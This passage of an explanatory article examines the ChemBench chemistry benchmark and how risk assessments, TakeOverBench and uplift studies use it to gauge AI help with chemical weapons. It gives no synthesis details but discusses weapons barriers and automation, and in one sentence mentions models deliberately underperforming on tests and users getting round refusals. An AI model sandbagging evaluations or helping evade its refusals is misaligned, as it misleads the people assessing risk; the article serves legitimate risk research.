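# ChemBench and the debate over AI chemical weapons risk

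## What is ChemBench, and what did it find?

ChemBench is a fixed set of more than 2,700 chemistry questions with known answers. Researchers at Friedrich Schiller University Jena, in Germany, used it to compare human chemists with large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions and follow instructions in ordinary language. ChemBench is a knowledge benchmark, meaning that researchers use it to score what a model knows or can work out. *Nature Chemistry* published the study on 20 May 2025, according to chemeurope.com's reprint of the university's press release, *Artificial intelligence in modern chemistry*.

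The test has drawn attention beyond chemists because chemistry is dual-use, meaning the same knowledge and tools can serve legitimate or harmful ends. Someone who knows what makes a compound poisonous can use that knowledge to store it safely or to hurt people. One group of ChemBench questions deals with toxicity and safety, and people who assess the risk of AI-assisted chemical weapons have since reused questions from the set. ChemBench's developers originally built the test because they were training chemistry models and could not tell how good the models were.

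### Origins

Kevin Maik Jablonka, who leads the work, is a chemist by training. He heads a research group at the University of Jena and the Helmholtz Institute for Polymers in Energy Applications. He writes on the university's *Group Members* page that chemists spend much of their time repeating failures and gathering experience, and that data-driven methods could help. He began working with language models early. In 2023 he published a paper on predicting chemical properties such as solubility with a GPT model, written with his doctoral supervisor, Berend Smit, and two others. Smit said in a release on the German science news service idw that the tool was as easy to use as a literature search.

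Jablonka and Michael Pieler then launched ChemNLP, an open project to train general-purpose models for chemistry. Such a model can attempt almost any chemical task, and nobody can test them all, so its trainers have to choose which ones to test. In *Behind the ChemBench Paper*, a post on a Springer Nature community site, Jablonka recalls that they looked for an existing benchmark and found none that suited them. He had just finished his doctorate and was setting up his group. After conversations with Philippe Schwaller, a co-author of the 2023 paper, he began to collect questions. This became a team-building activity for the new group, with every member gathering and reviewing questions daily. The project took months, though he had expected it to take weeks.

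Marking the answers was difficult because a program that only compares strings of characters will mark some correct answers wrong. One model may write a quantity as 0.00012 and another as 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, and chemists use Roman numerals for the charge state of a metal. The group wrote software to deal with such cases one at a time. According to LamaLab's *Welcome to ChemBench*, the documentation from Jablonka's laboratory, the software accepts numerical answers as well as multiple-choice ones, and it can use a second language model to pick the final answer out of a long reply. It also detects and reports refusals, which matters for questions about poisons because a model may refuse a question it could answer correctly. A low score could then reflect the developer's safety training more than any gap in the model's ability at chemistry.

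### The human baseline

The group had questions and a marking program, but no way to interpret a score. Jablonka asks in his post whether 20%, 50% or 80% correct would have been impressive, which is impossible to answer without a comparison. So the group set out to obtain a human baseline, people's scores on the same questions, to compare with the models' scores.

The group had stored the molecules in its questions as SMILES strings, which write a structure as a line of characters. Ethanol is just "CCO", but the string for a drug molecule can run to dozens of symbols, and most chemists think in drawings. To make the questions readable for people, the group built a website that drew the molecules and tracked each participant's progress, and invited colleagues to take the test.

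Nineteen chemists took part. Marco Körner, the university's press officer, writes in *Artificial intelligence in modern chemistry* that the questions follow typical chemistry curricula, range from organic to analytical chemistry, and include both basic knowledge and hard problems. For part of the study, the chemists could use aids such as Google or chemistry programs. The models had no such help and, Jablonka says in the same article, drew only on what they had learned from their training data. The group also tested two agents, which are language models that can use external tools. Neither agent performed as well as the best models without tools.

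Körner calls the 19 human participants experienced experts, while Jablonka's post mentions chemistry PhD students among them. These descriptions can both be true, but they suggest different levels of expertise. The ChemBench team also recruited through its own circle of colleagues. Working chemists specialize, so a polymer chemist may not have looked at a question on inorganic chemistry since the second year of university, whereas a language model has no specialty. A broad test based on curricula therefore favors the model somewhat, and beating the average of these 19 people is easier than beating the right specialist on each question.

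### Results

The best models did better than the chemists. Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions*, a news report on an early version of the study, said they led across all topics. Jablonka is slightly more careful in his own post, writing that leading models beat people on significant portions of the benchmark and that many of them beat the PhD students. He uses the word "superhuman" only for performance on these tests. He told the university that some models were more efficient than humans even on very demanding textbook-type questions.

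Developers train their models on text that includes plenty of textbook chemistry, with many questions and answers of the "textbook-type" kind, so the models are well prepared for questions modeled on a curriculum. The result is still remarkable, since the chemists had search engines for part of the study and the models did not.

The group also measured the models' calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and states 90% confidence each time. If about 90 of the answers are right, the model is well calibrated. If only 60 are right, it is overconfident, and a user who trusts the stated figure will expect about 10 wrong answers but get 40. A model can be well calibrated without being accurate, for example if it gets half the questions right and states 50% confidence each time.

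The chemists did better on this measure. Some admitted that they could not answer a question with certainty, while the best models often gave wrong answers with great confidence. Jablonka found the contrast particularly noticeable on questions about interpreting chemical structures, such as predicting NMR spectra.

Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy is one of the main ways chemists identify a molecule. The chemist places a sample in a strong magnetic field and applies radio waves. The nuclei of certain atoms, including hydrogen, respond at frequencies that shift slightly depending on the atoms nearby, and the instrument records these responses as a row of peaks called a spectrum. Ethanol has hydrogen atoms in three different surroundings, so its spectrum usually shows three groups of peaks. Benzene has six hydrogen atoms, but they produce a single signal because the molecule's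 symmetry makes them equivalent. Predicting a spectrum therefore requires seeing the molecule's shape and symmetry, which a line of SMILES characters does not display. This may be why models that recall facts well did badly on this task, though that is conjecture.

On these questions, the models gave clear-sounding answers that sometimes contained fundamental errors, while the chemists hesitated and questioned their own conclusions. Körner does not say how often these errors occurred. Chemistry World reported the same two weaknesses from the earlier version: the models could not reliably apply chemical reasoning or accurately evaluate their own performance.

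Later models still show some of this weakness. Blopig's *GPT-5 achieves state-of-the-art chemical intelligence*, a blog post about a different chemistry test called ChemIQ, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 70% overall and was nearly perfect in four of eight categories. But GPT-5 solved only 3 of 50 problems that required working out a molecule's structure from two-dimensional NMR data (spectra that show which atoms are connected or close to each other), while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 10. These problems go from spectrum to molecule, the reverse of the ones Jablonka mentioned, but they require the same understanding.

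AI systems built to interpret spectra do much better. Jablonka's group and its partners have since developed SECS, which matches spectra to candidate molecules and then adds or removes atoms and bonds step by step until the candidates fit the measurement. Körner (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence evaluates chemical spectra in minutes* that SECS performed about as well as the participating chemists in a pilot study with 20 hard NMR problems. The NMR finding in ChemBench therefore applies to general language models at the time of testing and doesn't show a limit on what AI can do with spectra.

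### Newer scores

The published results cover models from 2024 and early 2025, and scores have risen considerably since. LamaLab's *ChemBenchmark*, an older leaderboard on the project's site, lists models released up to 2024. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks first with 49.8% of questions correct, followed by GPT-4 with 48.4%, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo has 26%. If scores in the study's early version were similar, a model could have outscored the chemists and still answered half the questions incorrectly.

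By August 2025 other teams were reporting much higher scores. *Intern-S1* (Bai, Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports 83.4% for the team's own science model, also called Intern-S1, compared with 83.3% for Grok-4, 82.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 81.6% for OpenAI's o3. The last three were frontier models, meaning they were among the most capable general-purpose models at the time.

ChemBench scores have risen, but the teams ran the test differently, so the gap between 50% and 83% is not a reliable measure of progress in chemistry. *A Cloud-based Multi-Agentic Workflow for Science* (January 2026) describes an agent system that completed 2,521 of 2,786 ChemBench queries. It got 93% right in general chemistry, 85% in organic chemistry and 59% in analytical chemistry. Its lowest score was 42%, in toxicity and safety, where the best of the 31 models in the comparison scored only six points higher.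 The unweighted average of the best results in the eight listed topics is about 76%, which is lower than Bai and colleagues reported for single models five months earlier. Either the easier topics hold most of the questions or the two teams scored the answers differently.

High scores on an old test also call for caution. Other teams can evidently obtain the questions, so developers may have trained later models on them, deliberately or by accident. A model needs less knowledge of chemistry to answer a question it was trained on.

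The uneven topic scores matter to the weapons debate because, in the January 2026 comparison, models did worst on the topic closest to chemical harm. Some of the low scores may be due to refusals, and some may be because toxicity questions are harder or have more disputable answers. Whatever the cause, an overall score above 80% is a bad guide to how models perform on that topic.

The finding about agents is also out of date. *S1-NexusAgent* (2026) describes an agent system that its developers believe has the best ChemBench results to date. They credit retrieving outside knowledge for a notable improvement on toxicity and safety. When they replaced the language model that carries out the system's steps with a much smaller one, the score fell by 10.6 points. Tools seem to help, but a good part of an agent's score still depends on its language model.

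Jablonka's laboratory has meanwhile extended the ChemBench software to models that read images as well as text. In a follow-up study, Jablonka and Körner, in *The limits of AI in materials science*, report that such models perceive content very well and reach their limits in more complex scientific processes. (An unrelated benchmark shares the name. The ChemBench of Chen, Monshizadeh and colleagues, in *LLMs as Lab Engineers*, tests advice on running and repairing analytical instruments, and its scores have nothing to do with the ones above.)

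### What the design leaves out

ChemBench consists entirely of questions answered on a screen. A model can correctly identify the product of a reaction without anyone weighing out a reagent, keeping a flask at the right temperature or noticing that the mixture has turned the wrong color. The test also doesn't require anyone to obtain chemicals or equipment, whereas a person who wants to make something has to find a supplier, pay and, for controlled substances, get past legal restrictions.

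*Crucible* (November 2026), a benchmark for ordinary chemistry research, argues that existing evaluations leave much of the chemistry workflow untested. It gives AI agents 75 specialized tools and checks whether their output is chemically valid. One task is to turn a written procedure into commands for a liquid-handling robot. The agents struggled most with planning syntheses and with improving a reaction over repeated rounds of experiment. Even this benchmark uses a simulated robot and takes its measurements from published data.

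ChemBench's most important omission for the risk debate is uplift, meaning how much more a person can achieve with an AI model than with other available means, such as a web search. ChemBench compares models' scores with chemists' scores, whereas measuring uplift requires comparing people who have a model with people who don't. For example, a researcher could give two groups of students the same laboratory problem and let both search the web, but let only the second group consult a model. If the first group completed 40% of the steps and the second 45%, the uplift would be five percentage points, however well the model did on an exam. ChemBench's chemists did have aids for part of the study, but the ones that Körner lists are Google and chemistry programs. The study did not compare chemists working with a language model to chemists working without one.

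## Who has used ChemBench as evidence about chemical weapons risk?

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory used about a quarter of ChemBench's questions in a risk assessment in July 2025, and two advocacy groups display ChemBench scores on a website about dangerous AI capabilities. Other writers tend to mention ChemBench in lists of chemistry tests, without relying on any particular score. AI developers have more often used the chemistry part of a different test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). A proxy is a substitute that researchers measure when the thing they care about is hard or unsafe to measure.

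### The Shanghai risk assessment

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports the laboratory's tests of 18 language models. The tests used a policy framework that the laboratory had written with Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organization. The framework sets a red line and a yellow line for each area of risk. The red line marks an intolerable outcome, and a developer whose model reaches it should suspend development or deployment. The yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release.

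For chemical weapons, the researchers worried mainly that a model could make a known weapon easier to acquire, especially for novices and for highly skilled people working alone. They combined five scores from four tests. Three scores measure knowledge, and two measure how often a model refuses a harmful request. They tested some models both with and without a step-by-step reasoning mode, which gave 21 sets of scores.

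| Test | Items | Lowest and highest score | Value used for the yellow line |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Chemistry (knowledge relevant to chemical weapons and explosives) | 408 | 53.2% to 79.4% correct | 43.3% |
| ChemBench, toxicity and safety | 675 | 30.0% to 47.7% correct | 80% |
| SciKnowEval, predicting whether a molecule is toxic | 870 | 39.8% to 62.9% correct | 80% |
| SciKnowEval, harmful requests | 454 | 1.3% to 92.7% refused | 80% |
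| SOSBench-Chemistry, harmful requests, some in disguised wording | 600 | 31.1% to 93.9% refused | 80% |

On the ChemBench questions, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first with 47.7%, just ahead of OpenAI's o4-mini with 47.6%. Alibaba's small Qwen-2.5-7B came last. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came first on WMDP-Chemistry with 79.4%, but only ninth of 21 on ChemBench with 40.9%. The two tests evidently measure different knowledge, even though the laboratory treats both as signs of hazardous chemical capability.

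The yellow line for chemistry is a "safety score" of 51.3%. To calculate a model's safety score, the researchers reverse each knowledge result, so that a model with 70% correct answers earns 30 points, and they leave the refusal rates as they are. Then they average the five numbers. The line is the score of an imaginary model that matches human experts on WMDP-Chemistry, gets 80% on the other two knowledge tests and refuses 80% of the requests in both refusal tests:

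(56.7 + 20 + 20 + 80 + 80) / 5 = 51.3

A model with a lower safety score has crossed the line. (The laboratory writes that most models "exceed" the threshold, by which it means that they fall on the dangerous side.)

ChemBench is one of five components, and its value in the formula is a placeholder of 80%, which the laboratory calls a preliminary figure for expert-level performance. The laboratory's results table leaves ChemBench's expert baseline blank, although 19 chemists had taken the test in Jena. The only measured human score in the formula is the 43.3% for WMDP-Chemistry, which comes from two experts working without outside resources. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, an essay in a newsletter on open-source intelligence, describes the line as anchored on that score. The essay is right that no other component has a measured baseline, but the other four components all use the round figure of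 80%.

ChemBench also made the models look safer under this formula. Every model scored far below 80%, the level the laboratory treated as expert, so each earned between 52 and 70 points from that component, while the imaginary model at the line earns 20. If the laboratory had set expert level at 45%, for example, the line would have risen from 51.3 to 58.3. The best-known near miss, o4-mini, has a safety score of 51.1, so it would have fallen short by about seven points instead of less than one.

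In the published scores, 20 of the 21 results fall below the line. Only Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B is above it, with 68.1. The others fall below because they refused too few harmful requests. On the three knowledge tests combined, every model's result is safer than the line requires, because low scores on ChemBench and toxicity prediction outweigh high scores on WMDP-Chemistry. Gemini 2.5 Flash has a safety score of 39.8, largely because it refused only 4.2% of SciKnowEval's harmful requests. If it had refused 80% of the requests in both sets, with the same chemistry knowledge, it would have scored 55.9 and cleared the line.

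The laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and it wrote that further claims would need detailed threat modeling and deeper assessment. It found no model that had crossed a red line. It made a stronger claim about chemistry, stating that hazardous knowledge "could be readily accessible across current LLMs." That claim rests on WMDP-Chemistry, where every model outscored the two experts. The ChemBench scores, all below 50%, would not have supported it on their own.

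### Later versions of the assessment

In version 1.5 of the laboratory's report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on cyber offense, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. Their overview still lists the chemical task from the first version, but they report no new chemical results and cite neither ChemBench nor WMDP. The ChemBench results in this series therefore describe models available by July 2025.

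The underlying framework has reached version 2.0. Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI wrote a companion to it for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The companion, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), adopts the red and yellow lines of version 2.0 and lists cyber offense, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control among the areas it covers. That list does not include chemical weapons.

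Concordia AI also runs a separate monitoring platform that tracks chemical risk as one of four areas. Its first report covered the third quarter of 2025. A summary, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, reports that the highest chemical risk index rose 17% over the previous year. For chemistry, the summary cites WMDP-Chemistry and SOSBench-Chemistry but does not mention ChemBench. Only 30% of models refused more than 80% of SOSBench's harmful chemistry requests. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform in July 2026, and its *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported the next month that risk indices had risen severalfold.

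### TakeOverBench

TakeOverBench is a website that tracks AI progress toward what its makers call a takeover, possibly ending in human extinction. PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory launched it on 22 January 2026. The site starts from nine dangerous capabilities defined in a 2023 paper on extreme risks, including weapons acquisition (Otto, 2026, *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*). The makers say they evaluated dozens of public benchmarks and matched the most rigorous and relevant ones to these capabilities.

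TakeOverBench uses ChemBench to represent the capability it calls *Chemical weapons development*. Its page on the capability defines it broadly, as designing synthesis routes for chemical agents, giving usable instructions for assembling and deploying a weapon, enabling the creation of new toxic compounds, and speeding up production with technical advice. Below the definition, the page gives ChemBench's top score, 66% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. ChemBench has no tasks on assembling or deploying a weapon, so the score measures at most a small part of the capability.

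The makers say they chose ChemBench for practical reasons. They considered WMDP-Chemistry but saw signs that its scores had stopped rising enough to tell newer models apart. LabBench looked promising but had no public leaderboard. ChemSafetyBench dealt more directly with safety, but its results covered outdated models and its makers restricted access to the data. ChemBench was relevant to chemistry and, they wrote, had a "regularly updated leaderboard."

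Later results support their point about WMDP-Chemistry. Concordia AI found in its summary that scores had risen only slightly in a year and varied little across models. In November 2026, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gave a top score of 78.2%, for Z.AI's GLM-5.3, slightly lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash's score in Shanghai 16 months earlier. The models and test conditions differ, so this does not prove that models have stopped learning relevant chemistry. Newer models may refuse more questions, or some of the answer keys may be wrong. Either way, the test no longer distinguishes well between the leading models.

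In April 2026, the TakeOverBench page showed that its ChemBench leaderboard had gone 13 months without an update. That figure fits the age of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, so the counter probably runs from the newest model on the list. The site displays such gaps to encourage people to run benchmarks on newer models. But by August 2025 Bai and colleagues had reported ChemBench scores above 80% for four models, so a visitor who took 66% as the state of the art would have underestimated it substantially.

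Two of the 19 scores on the page look wrong. DeepSeek R1, a strong reasoning model from January 2025, has a score of 1%. GPT-4 has 41%, below the 47% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a generally weaker model. TakeOverBench takes its scores from the ChemBench project's site and lists these two without explanation.

The Shanghai results make the DeepSeek entry very hard to believe. The table below shows the whole-benchmark scores on TakeOverBench beside the Shanghai scores on toxicity and safety questions. The Shanghai researchers used later releases of GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1.

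| Model | Whole benchmark, on TakeOverBench | Toxicity and safety only, in Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66% | 45.8% with reasoning, 47.7% without |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 43.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 58% | 40.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 53% | 36.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1% | 44.9% |

Six of the seven models score 14 to 20 points lower on toxicity and safety than on the whole benchmark, while DeepSeek R1 scores 44 points higher. R1's overall score is about 1%, far below what random guessing on multiple-choice questions would get, so the marking program must have counted nearly all of its replies as wrong for some reason other than chemistry. The most likely reason, though this is inference, is that the program failed to find the final answer after R1's long chain of reasoning, or that a length limit cut the reply off. Refusals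 are a poor explanation because a later release of R1 refused only 18.5% of SciKnowEval's openly harmful chemistry requests, and most of ChemBench is ordinary chemistry.

The GPT-4 entry is less extreme. GPT-4 was far ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo on LamaLab's older leaderboard but is behind it on the newer list from the same project. A change in the prompt, the scoring or the model version could have caused the reversal, but again there is no published explanation.

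If GPT-4's score is an error, it could also affect TakeOverBench's forecasts. According to its *Benchmarks* page, the site fits an S-shaped curve to the record scores over time and extends it from the most recent record holder. GPT-4, released in March 2023, is the oldest model in the ChemBench table and so would supply the first record. If its true score is higher than 41%, the curve starts too low and progress looks faster than it was. DeepSeek R1 never held the record, so its 1% score should not affect the curve. The forecast still starts from a model from February 2025.

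As in the January 2026 comparison, the overall score is a poor guide to how well a model answers toxicity and safety questions. TakeOverBench shows Claude 3.7 Sonnet's overall score of 66% under a heading about weapons, but in the Shanghai evaluation the model got fewer than half of the toxicity and safety questions right.

### Official reports

The International AI Safety Reports, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarize research on AI risks for governments. In the January 2025 edition, ChemBench is not among entries 373 to 435 of the reference list, which cover most of the section on chemical and biological weapons. It could still appear elsewhere in the list.

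The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how AI developers assess such risks themselves. Several have published safety frameworks since 2023, most of which focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, and autonomous behavior. Many of them describe how developers model an attacker's possible steps, have testers try to draw harmful help from a model, and run dangerous capability evaluations. A chemistry benchmark can be one of these evaluations, but the frameworks vary in how often developers run them and which results should trigger action.

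The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the global ban, released a report on AI in March 2026 from a working group of its Scientific Advisory Board. The essay *Mind the Chemical Gap* describes the report's main message as optimistic, since AI could help the OPCW sift through countries' declarations and corroborate reports of attacks. The essay then names ChemBench, WMDP, ChemSafetyBench and SOSBench, and argues that they all test whether a model knows dangerous chemistry, can reason about it or refuses to discuss it. None tests whether a model can help an analyst find a hidden weapons program in customs records, satellite images and procurement filings. That is a fair description of ChemBench, and finding such a program matters more to an inspector than doing well on a chemistry exam.

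The essay is weaker evidence of the OPCW's own view. It presents the OPCW's report as acknowledging that AI developers undertest chemical risk because they treat biology as a stand-in. However, it cites independent commentary for this criticism, published in November 2025, four months before the OPCW released the report. The criticism may well be correct, but this citation cannot show that the OPCW made it.

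### AI developers and governments

The complaint about biology applies to at least one leading developer. According to *Mind the Chemical Gap*, OpenAI puts biological and chemical capability in a single category and uses biological evaluations to decide whether a model has reached a high-risk level. The Shanghai laboratory notes that OpenAI classed ChatGPT Agent as "High" in that combined category. Under such a system, any chemistry score has limited influence on how a developer treats a model.

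*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) observes that most frontier developers publish their chemical and biological tests in the reports that accompany new models. When they name a chemistry test, it is often WMDP. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists WMDP's biology and chemistry parts for one developer, along with two biological tests, BioLP-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test. The Beam report also uses WMDP-Chemistry for its chemical weapons assessment. Beam answered 62.4% of the questions correctly, well below the 77% scored by Kimi K3 and two GLM models.

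A developer that has to report on weapons risk will find it easier to justify using WMDP than ChemBench. WMDP's chemistry questions cover procurement, purification, deployment and ways around controls, as the Beam report explains, so they are closer to the stages of a weapons effort than ChemBench's questions on the toxicity and safety of chemicals. ChemBench covers chemistry more broadly, which makes it more useful to someone choosing a research assistant.

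In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reports results from its own evaluations. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models now outperform PhD-level experts in chemistry and biology at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting in the lab. These tasks are closer to practical work than multiple-choice questions are. AISI is indirectly linked to ChemBench because the Shanghai laboratory ran the 675 questions on Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software. Anyone can use Inspect, so this isn't evidence of AISI's opinion of the benchmark.

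Researchers have proposed a new test, CHEMRISK, with the US Department of Energy in mind. *EAIRA* (2025) describes it as a way to check how models handle sensitive chemical knowledge, especially about energetic materials, which include explosives. It draws on crystal structures and patents and covers chemical understanding, molecular design and synthesis. On a subset of the questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both converted SMILES strings into chemical names without error. In molecular design, o1 scored 100% and GPT-4o scored 40%.

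## Does a high chemistry score show that a model could help make a weapon?

A high score does not show this by itself, because making a weapon takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as knowledge. People who treat the score as a warning are making an argument that they seldom spell out:

1. The model answers chemistry questions well.
2. The same knowledge is useful for making chemical weapons.
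3. A lack of that knowledge is what stops people from making them.
4. So the model raises the risk of an attack.

### Testing the argument

ChemBench supports the first premise for chemistry as a whole, but less strongly for toxicity and safety, where every model in the Shanghai assessment got fewer than half of the questions right. Multiple-choice tests can also make a model look more useful than it is, because they supply a list of possible answers that someone with a failed reaction would not have. The *Beam Model Technical Report* explains that for WMDP-Chemistry, the software shows the model a question with four lettered options and checks which letter the model rates as most likely. The report also warns that higher accuracy does not prove a practical weapons capability.

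The second premise is largely true, since chemists plan the synthesis of a drug and of a poison with the same methods. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the working group's full report, recounts a 2022 study in which researchers repurposed a commercial drug-discovery model to generate tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be very toxic, some of them related to known chemical warfare agents. Somebody would still have to make the molecules. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), a benchmark from a company building a facility to make small molecules, separates general chemistry knowledge from deeper reasoning and from the ability to do chemistry work. ChemBench does not test that ability.

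Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. The OPCW's working group writes that would-be makers of highly toxic chemicals have historically needed starting chemicals, specialized equipment, suppliers and extensive tacit knowledge, which is practical skill learned by doing and hard to put into words. A chemist uses this skill to rescue a failing reaction or make a larger batch. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that some experts still consider these barriers significant for novices. They add that much of the relevant information is already on the internet, though AI helps novices find and understand it faster.

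Records of past plots are consistent with this but don't settle it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) cites a database of 387 chemical plots in which somebody apparently meant to release an agent. The plotters used an agent in 214 of them (about 55%) and caused 100 or more casualties in 11 (about 3%). Ignorance of chemistry could partly explain why so few plots harmed many people, but so could small quantities, poor materials or failed delivery. The database also omits people who gave up before there was a plot to record, and ignorance may have stopped many of them.

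### What knowledge tests are good for

Knowledge tests are cheap to run, and researchers can repeat them on every new model without anyone handling a dangerous chemical. Studies with people take far more work. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 participants, and needed dozens of specialists to grade the work. A developer that releases several models a year cannot run a study that size for each one.

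A model that fails basic questions about reactions is unlikely to guide a novice through a long synthesis, so a low score can also be reassuring. But it isn't reassuring if it comes from refusals, because a user may find a way around them. Anthropic found that refusals lowered results in some of its weapons tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, so it took several scores from an earlier version of the model without safeguards. The agent results on ChemBench suggest that tools can also raise a model's score.

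So a knowledge test works best as a filter. A model that scores badly without deliberately underperforming probably doesn't need an expensive study, but one that scores well might.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that to make a weapon, a group must plan the work, acquire the materials and produce the chemical. Each number is the chance of completing a stage if the earlier ones have succeeded, so the chance of completing all three is the product of the numbers.

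| Invented case | Planning | Acquisition | Production | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Model improves planning | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| Model improves planning and production | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.018 |

A knowledge test gives evidence about the planning figure at most. In this example, even flawless planning would only double the group's chance, from 0.005 to 0.01. Raising the production figure from 0.1 to 0.2 would also double it, but exam questions can't show whether a model provides that increase. Including delivery as a further stage would lower every total.

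If the group had started with a planning figure of only 0.05, an increase to 0.9 would have multiplied its chance of success by 18. The third premise is therefore about people who have very little knowledge but could manage the rest of the work, because only they would benefit that much from more knowledge.

If a well-funded group has a 0.5 chance of success at each stage, its overall chance is 0.125. Better planning raises this to 0.225, a gain of ten percentage points, compared with less than half a point for the first group. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious movement that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, was one such well-funded group and had members with graduate degrees in chemistry. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Bengio and colleagues describe an unresolved debate over whether AI mainly makes skilled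 people more efficient or enables novices.

### Could automation lower the barriers?

The objection about practical skill assumes that a person has to do the practical work. The OPCW's working group examined three technologies that could change this.

- Synthesis-planning software works backward from a target molecule to simpler starting materials. It can suggest routes, reagents and conditions, and some services do little or nothing to check who their users are.
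- A cloud laboratory carries out experiments that customers submit over the internet. The OPCW cites a 2025 count of 15 organizations that run one.
- A self-driving laboratory uses AI to choose the next experiment as well as robots to carry it out.

The group writes that these could in principle be combined to let someone design and make a complex molecule without handling the chemicals or operating the equipment. Inspectors who look for suspicious purchases would then see only part of the activity. The group expects people to rely less on tacit expertise and recommends that the OPCW monitor the field and learn to assess it.

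These findings describe a trend. The group drew on published research and 26 presentations, and it did not report an experiment in which a novice used an automated laboratory to do work that would otherwise require a trained chemist. It also notes that automated laboratories are still most common in advanced research settings. Customers of a cloud laboratory work through a company that can check identities, screen requests and keep records, so an attacker who uses one to avoid the practical work takes on a new risk of discovery.

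The best demonstration with a real robot comes from biology. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biological tasks that also require software skills, reports that OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and ran a procedure that assembled DNA on a liquid-handling robot. The chemistry benchmark Crucible used a simulated robot. *ABC-Bench* points out that question-and-answer tests can't show whether a model can carry out work with many steps and tools. The agents it tested matched or exceeded human experts on such tasks, which suggests that models can do more than recite facts.

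If automation makes acquisition and production easier, knowledge scores will become more relevant to risk. In the invented example, ordinary groups would become more like the well-funded group, which gains much more from better planning.

### What uplift studies have found

Uplift studies are a more direct test than knowledge tests of whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Bengio and colleagues explain that these studies are needed because high scores on knowledge tests don't settle how much AI raises the risk. AI systems now match or exceed experts on many benchmarks of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and one model beat 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. But the effect on risk in practice remains substantially uncertain, partly because of material barriers and partly because uplift is so hard to study.

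A realistic experiment on chemical weapons could violate national security laws or the Chemical Weapons Convention, and its published results could help an attacker. Researchers therefore often use harmless substitute tasks, such as making a pharmaceutical. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, adds that laboratory work can injure participants and that no single study can answer every question about a threat.

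Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, list ten earlier studies of uplift, nine of them wholly or mainly about biology. The exception, a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts, covered a mix of weapon types and found no significant uplift. None of the ten studies had people do chemistry in a laboratory.

The recent biological studies include Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, and Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Two others, both small, are a pilot called *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) and an Anthropic trial that appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025).

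| Study | Field | Participants | Task | Result with AI, compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Chemistry (one of four fields) | 137 non-experts in the chemistry part | Write an attack plan | No technical uplift in chemistry |
| Hong and colleagues | Biology | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Biology | 57 novices | Solve problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
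| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | Biology | 10 people | Laboratory work | Trend in favor of AI, but too few people to be sure |
| Anthropic's trial, in Future of Life Institute | Biology | 8 to 10 per group | Draft an acquisition plan in up to two days | Uplift of 2.53 times with Claude Opus 4 |

#### The chemistry study

The chemistry participants in Gupta and colleagues' study had taken at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject but had not finished a degree in the field. Each had six hours to write a plan for a fictional lone attacker with a small budget. One group used an unreleased frontier model from the start, and two used a search engine. One of the search-engine groups returned for four more hours to revise its plans with the model. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

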